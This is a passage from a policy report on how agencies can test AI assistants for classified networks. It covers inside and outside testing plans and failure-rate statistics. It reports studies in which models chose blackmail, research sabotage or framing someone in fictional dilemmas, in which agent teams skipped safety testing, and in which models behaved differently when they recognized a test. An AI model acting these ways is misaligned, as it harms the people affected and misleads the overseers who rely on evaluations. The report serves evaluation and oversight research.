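| Other agents | Unknown | It assumes that another agent has checked the sources |

Outside testers could imitate much of this if an agency gave them an unclassified description of its assistant's instructions, tools and typical requests. A developer could also let outsiders test the government version of its model, which need not stay on classified networks. According to the court, Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced in August 2025 that they would offer Anthropic's government version to all three branches of government.

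So most of these differences are reasons to test the right setup, which doesn't always require a SCIF. Tests outside the classified network would still have two problems: the real files can't leave it, and an agency can't describe a difference it hasn't noticed.

### Whether good behavior carries over

How much do such differences matter? Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied whether good behavior that Anthropic teaches a model in one setting appears in another. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model with access to tools could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time on average. The researchers then gave it different kinds of further training:

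| Training material | Amount | Unethical choices afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of a model behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Chats advising users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% or less |

The last row is encouraging for outside testing. The advice chats involved no tools, and the user faced the dilemma, not the model. What the model learned from them still carried over to acting through tools, with about one twenty-eighth as much training material. A model whose good behavior generalizes this broadly might well behave the same way on a classified network.

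Training on examples that closely resembled a blackmail test improved the test score without improving results on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such examples, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. An agency that saw only the blackmail score would have been too confident about the model's behavior.

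Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models to behave well mostly through ordinary chats. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this was enough for chatting but did not carry over to work with tools. Even a small change could matter. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. An agency that renames its assistant makes a similar change, though newer models may be less sensitive to it.

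*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of agents while keeping the model the same. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, which was impossible because catching 95% would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, usually running each setup about 30 times.

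With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's program. When the task was to build a news recommender that balanced audience size against misinformation, the Mythos team scored only 3 points worse on safety than the single agent, the smallest gap of the five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse pattern, with a gap of about 1 point on sepsis and at least 12 on news. Srinivasan and colleagues concluded that operators can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of a single agent using the same model.

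One reason seems to be that each agent kept to its own assignment. Teams tested the finished sepsis program less often than single agents did, and they were less likely to try to fix harm when they found it. These differences statistically accounted for most of the sepsis gap but explained the news results less well. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

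The experiment is a limited guide to intelligence work. All the models were versions of Claude, and a team that missed more sepsis cases also saved more money, which was one of its goals. But the experiment still shows how testing one agent alone could mislead an agency that has one agent gather documents, a second write the assessment and a third check the citations. Outside testers could test such a team if the agency told them about it.

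A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can bias results either way. A model might behave well because it expects to be checked, or badly because it treats nothing in the simulation as real. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signs that all six models it examined distinguish tests from ordinary use. One outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs so often mentioned being in a test.

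Models don't always behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on eight experiments with 37 open models, warns against treating different forms of evaluation awareness as one. Realistic tests also help. In Carroll's simulations, the rate at which models showed signs of suspecting a test was much closer to the rate in real use than it was in traditional evaluations.

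Nobody ran any of these experiments on a classified network. They show that behavior sometimes carries over to a new setting and sometimes doesn't, and that testers can't reliably predict which will happen from results in the first setting. That is a good reason to test models on the classified network itself, but it doesn't show that they behave worse there.

### A large test outside and a small one inside

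An agency can do most of its testing outside and use a smaller sample inside to check whether the results hold. For the shipping assistant, this could work as follows:

1. The agency gives outside testers an unclassified description of the assistant, including its instructions, its tools and any other agents it works with.
2. The outside testers run thousands of tests on the government version, if the developer allows it, and the developer fixes the faults they find.
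3. The agency decides how many tests to run inside, what counts as a failure, and how many failures would lead to more testing.
4. Cleared staff run several hundred tests on a copy of the real assistant, with its real instructions and tools. They base the scenarios on a random selection of analysts' past requests.
5. If the inside results are clearly worse, the agency investigates and tests further before using the assistant. If they are similar, it starts using the assistant and monitors it.

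The agency would repeat the inside test after any major change to the model, instructions or tools. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which describes simulated tests for AI agents, recommends a similar progression. Testers would move selected scenarios from the simulator to a trial copy of the real software. Then they would try the agent in limited, monitored work, with a person approving any action that could have serious consequences.

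How many inside tests are enough? Suppose the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which is the rule of three.

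| Runs | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

Running the assistant 300 times without a failure supports the claim that it fails less than 1% of the time, and 3,000 runs without a failure support a claim of less than 0.1%. If one run fails, the agency would need about 475 runs in total to support the 1% claim.

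The office has to choose the number of runs in advance. If the true failure rate is 1%, a batch of 300 runs has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, so an office that ran ten batches and reported the best one would have about a 40% chance of getting a clean result. The 1% bound also assumes that the judge model catches every failure. If the judge catches only 80% of them, 300 runs with no detected failures support a bound of 1.25% instead.

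The more serious limitation is that the bound covers only situations like those in the sample. If all 300 requests are for two-page assessments in English, the bound doesn't cover translations of intercepted messages or any new use analysts find for the assistant next month.

Repeating the same few scenarios doesn't show how the assistant handles other situations. Suppose it always fails in one kind of situation, which makes up 10% of its work. Ten randomly chosen scenarios have a 35% chance of missing that situation entirely. Running each scenario 30 times gives 300 runs, but the chance of missing it is still 35%. With 300 different randomly chosen scenarios, the testers would almost certainly find it. NIST's AI 800-3 argues that evaluations are statistically sounder when evaluators explicitly choose a statistical model for analyzing their results. In this example, they would have to decide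 whether the 300 runs represent only the ten scenarios or all the work analysts might request.

An inside sample of 300 runs is good for detecting large differences in failure rates. Suppose the outside testers saw no failures in 3,000 runs and the inside testers saw three in 300. If the true failure rates were the same, the chance of all three failures occurring inside would be less than one in 1,000, so the agency should assume something is different. If there were only one failure in all the runs, it would occur inside by chance about 9% of the time, which is a reason to run more tests before drawing a conclusion.

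Smaller differences are harder to detect. If the assistant fails 1% of the time outside the network and 2% inside, testers would expect six failures in 300 inside runs instead of three. But even if the inside rate were also 1%, six or more failures would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so a sample this small could miss a doubling of the failure rate.

That may be acceptable for an assistant whose drafts an analyst checks, but not for one that proposes a thousand targets a day. The agency would want 3,000 or more runs of that system inside the classified network, and even an error rate "below 0.1%" would allow an average of up to one bad target a day.

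Once the tools are in place, the assistant and judge would finish the smaller test's 300 runs in a little over an hour, at the rate in the earlier computing example. A cleared tester could read 30 of the records in about a week. One small team could test many assistants this way, which makes the shortage of cleared evaluators much less of a problem.

### A comparison that would settle the question

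People disagree about whether tests outside the classified network are enough, but agencies could measure this by running the same tests inside and outside the network and comparing the results. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) made a similar comparison on unclassified systems. It compared results from chat websites with results from the interfaces that programmers use, with web search on and off, and looked at accuracy, citations and refusals to answer.

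A comparison for classified networks should change one thing at a time where possible, so that testers can find the cause of any difference:

| Setup | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Public model outside, with invented files | The starting point |
| Government version outside, with the same files | The effect of the government version's training |
| Government version outside, with imitations of the agency's instructions and tools | The effect of the setup, as far as outsiders can copy it |
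| The agency's real assistant inside, with the same invented files | Differences that outsiders missed |
| The agency's real assistant inside, with real files | The effect of secret data |

If failure rates changed only in the second and third rows, outside testers with access to the right version and a good description could measure nearly everything that matters. If the rates jumped in the fourth or fifth row, agencies would need more testing inside the classified network.

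The comparison would need more runs than a routine check. Testers would need about 770 runs in each of the five setups, or nearly 4,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 3%. They would also have to repeat the comparison with several developers' models and several kinds of assistant, because the gap between teams and single agents varied so much by model and task.

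Agencies could publish the differences without revealing what the assistants do. For example, they could report that assistants failed about twice as often inside the classified network, mainly when they had to read long documents, but leave out the tasks, the scenarios and the exact failure rates. Outside researchers could then make their stand-ins more realistic, and Congress would have a better idea of how much testing inside the network to fund.

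No agency appears to have published such a comparison. The Pentagon may already have some of the data, because when it tests new Claude models it compares their behavior with "model baselines", according to the district court. The court did not say what the baselines are. If they include the public versions of Claude, the Pentagon could start by comparing the results it already has.
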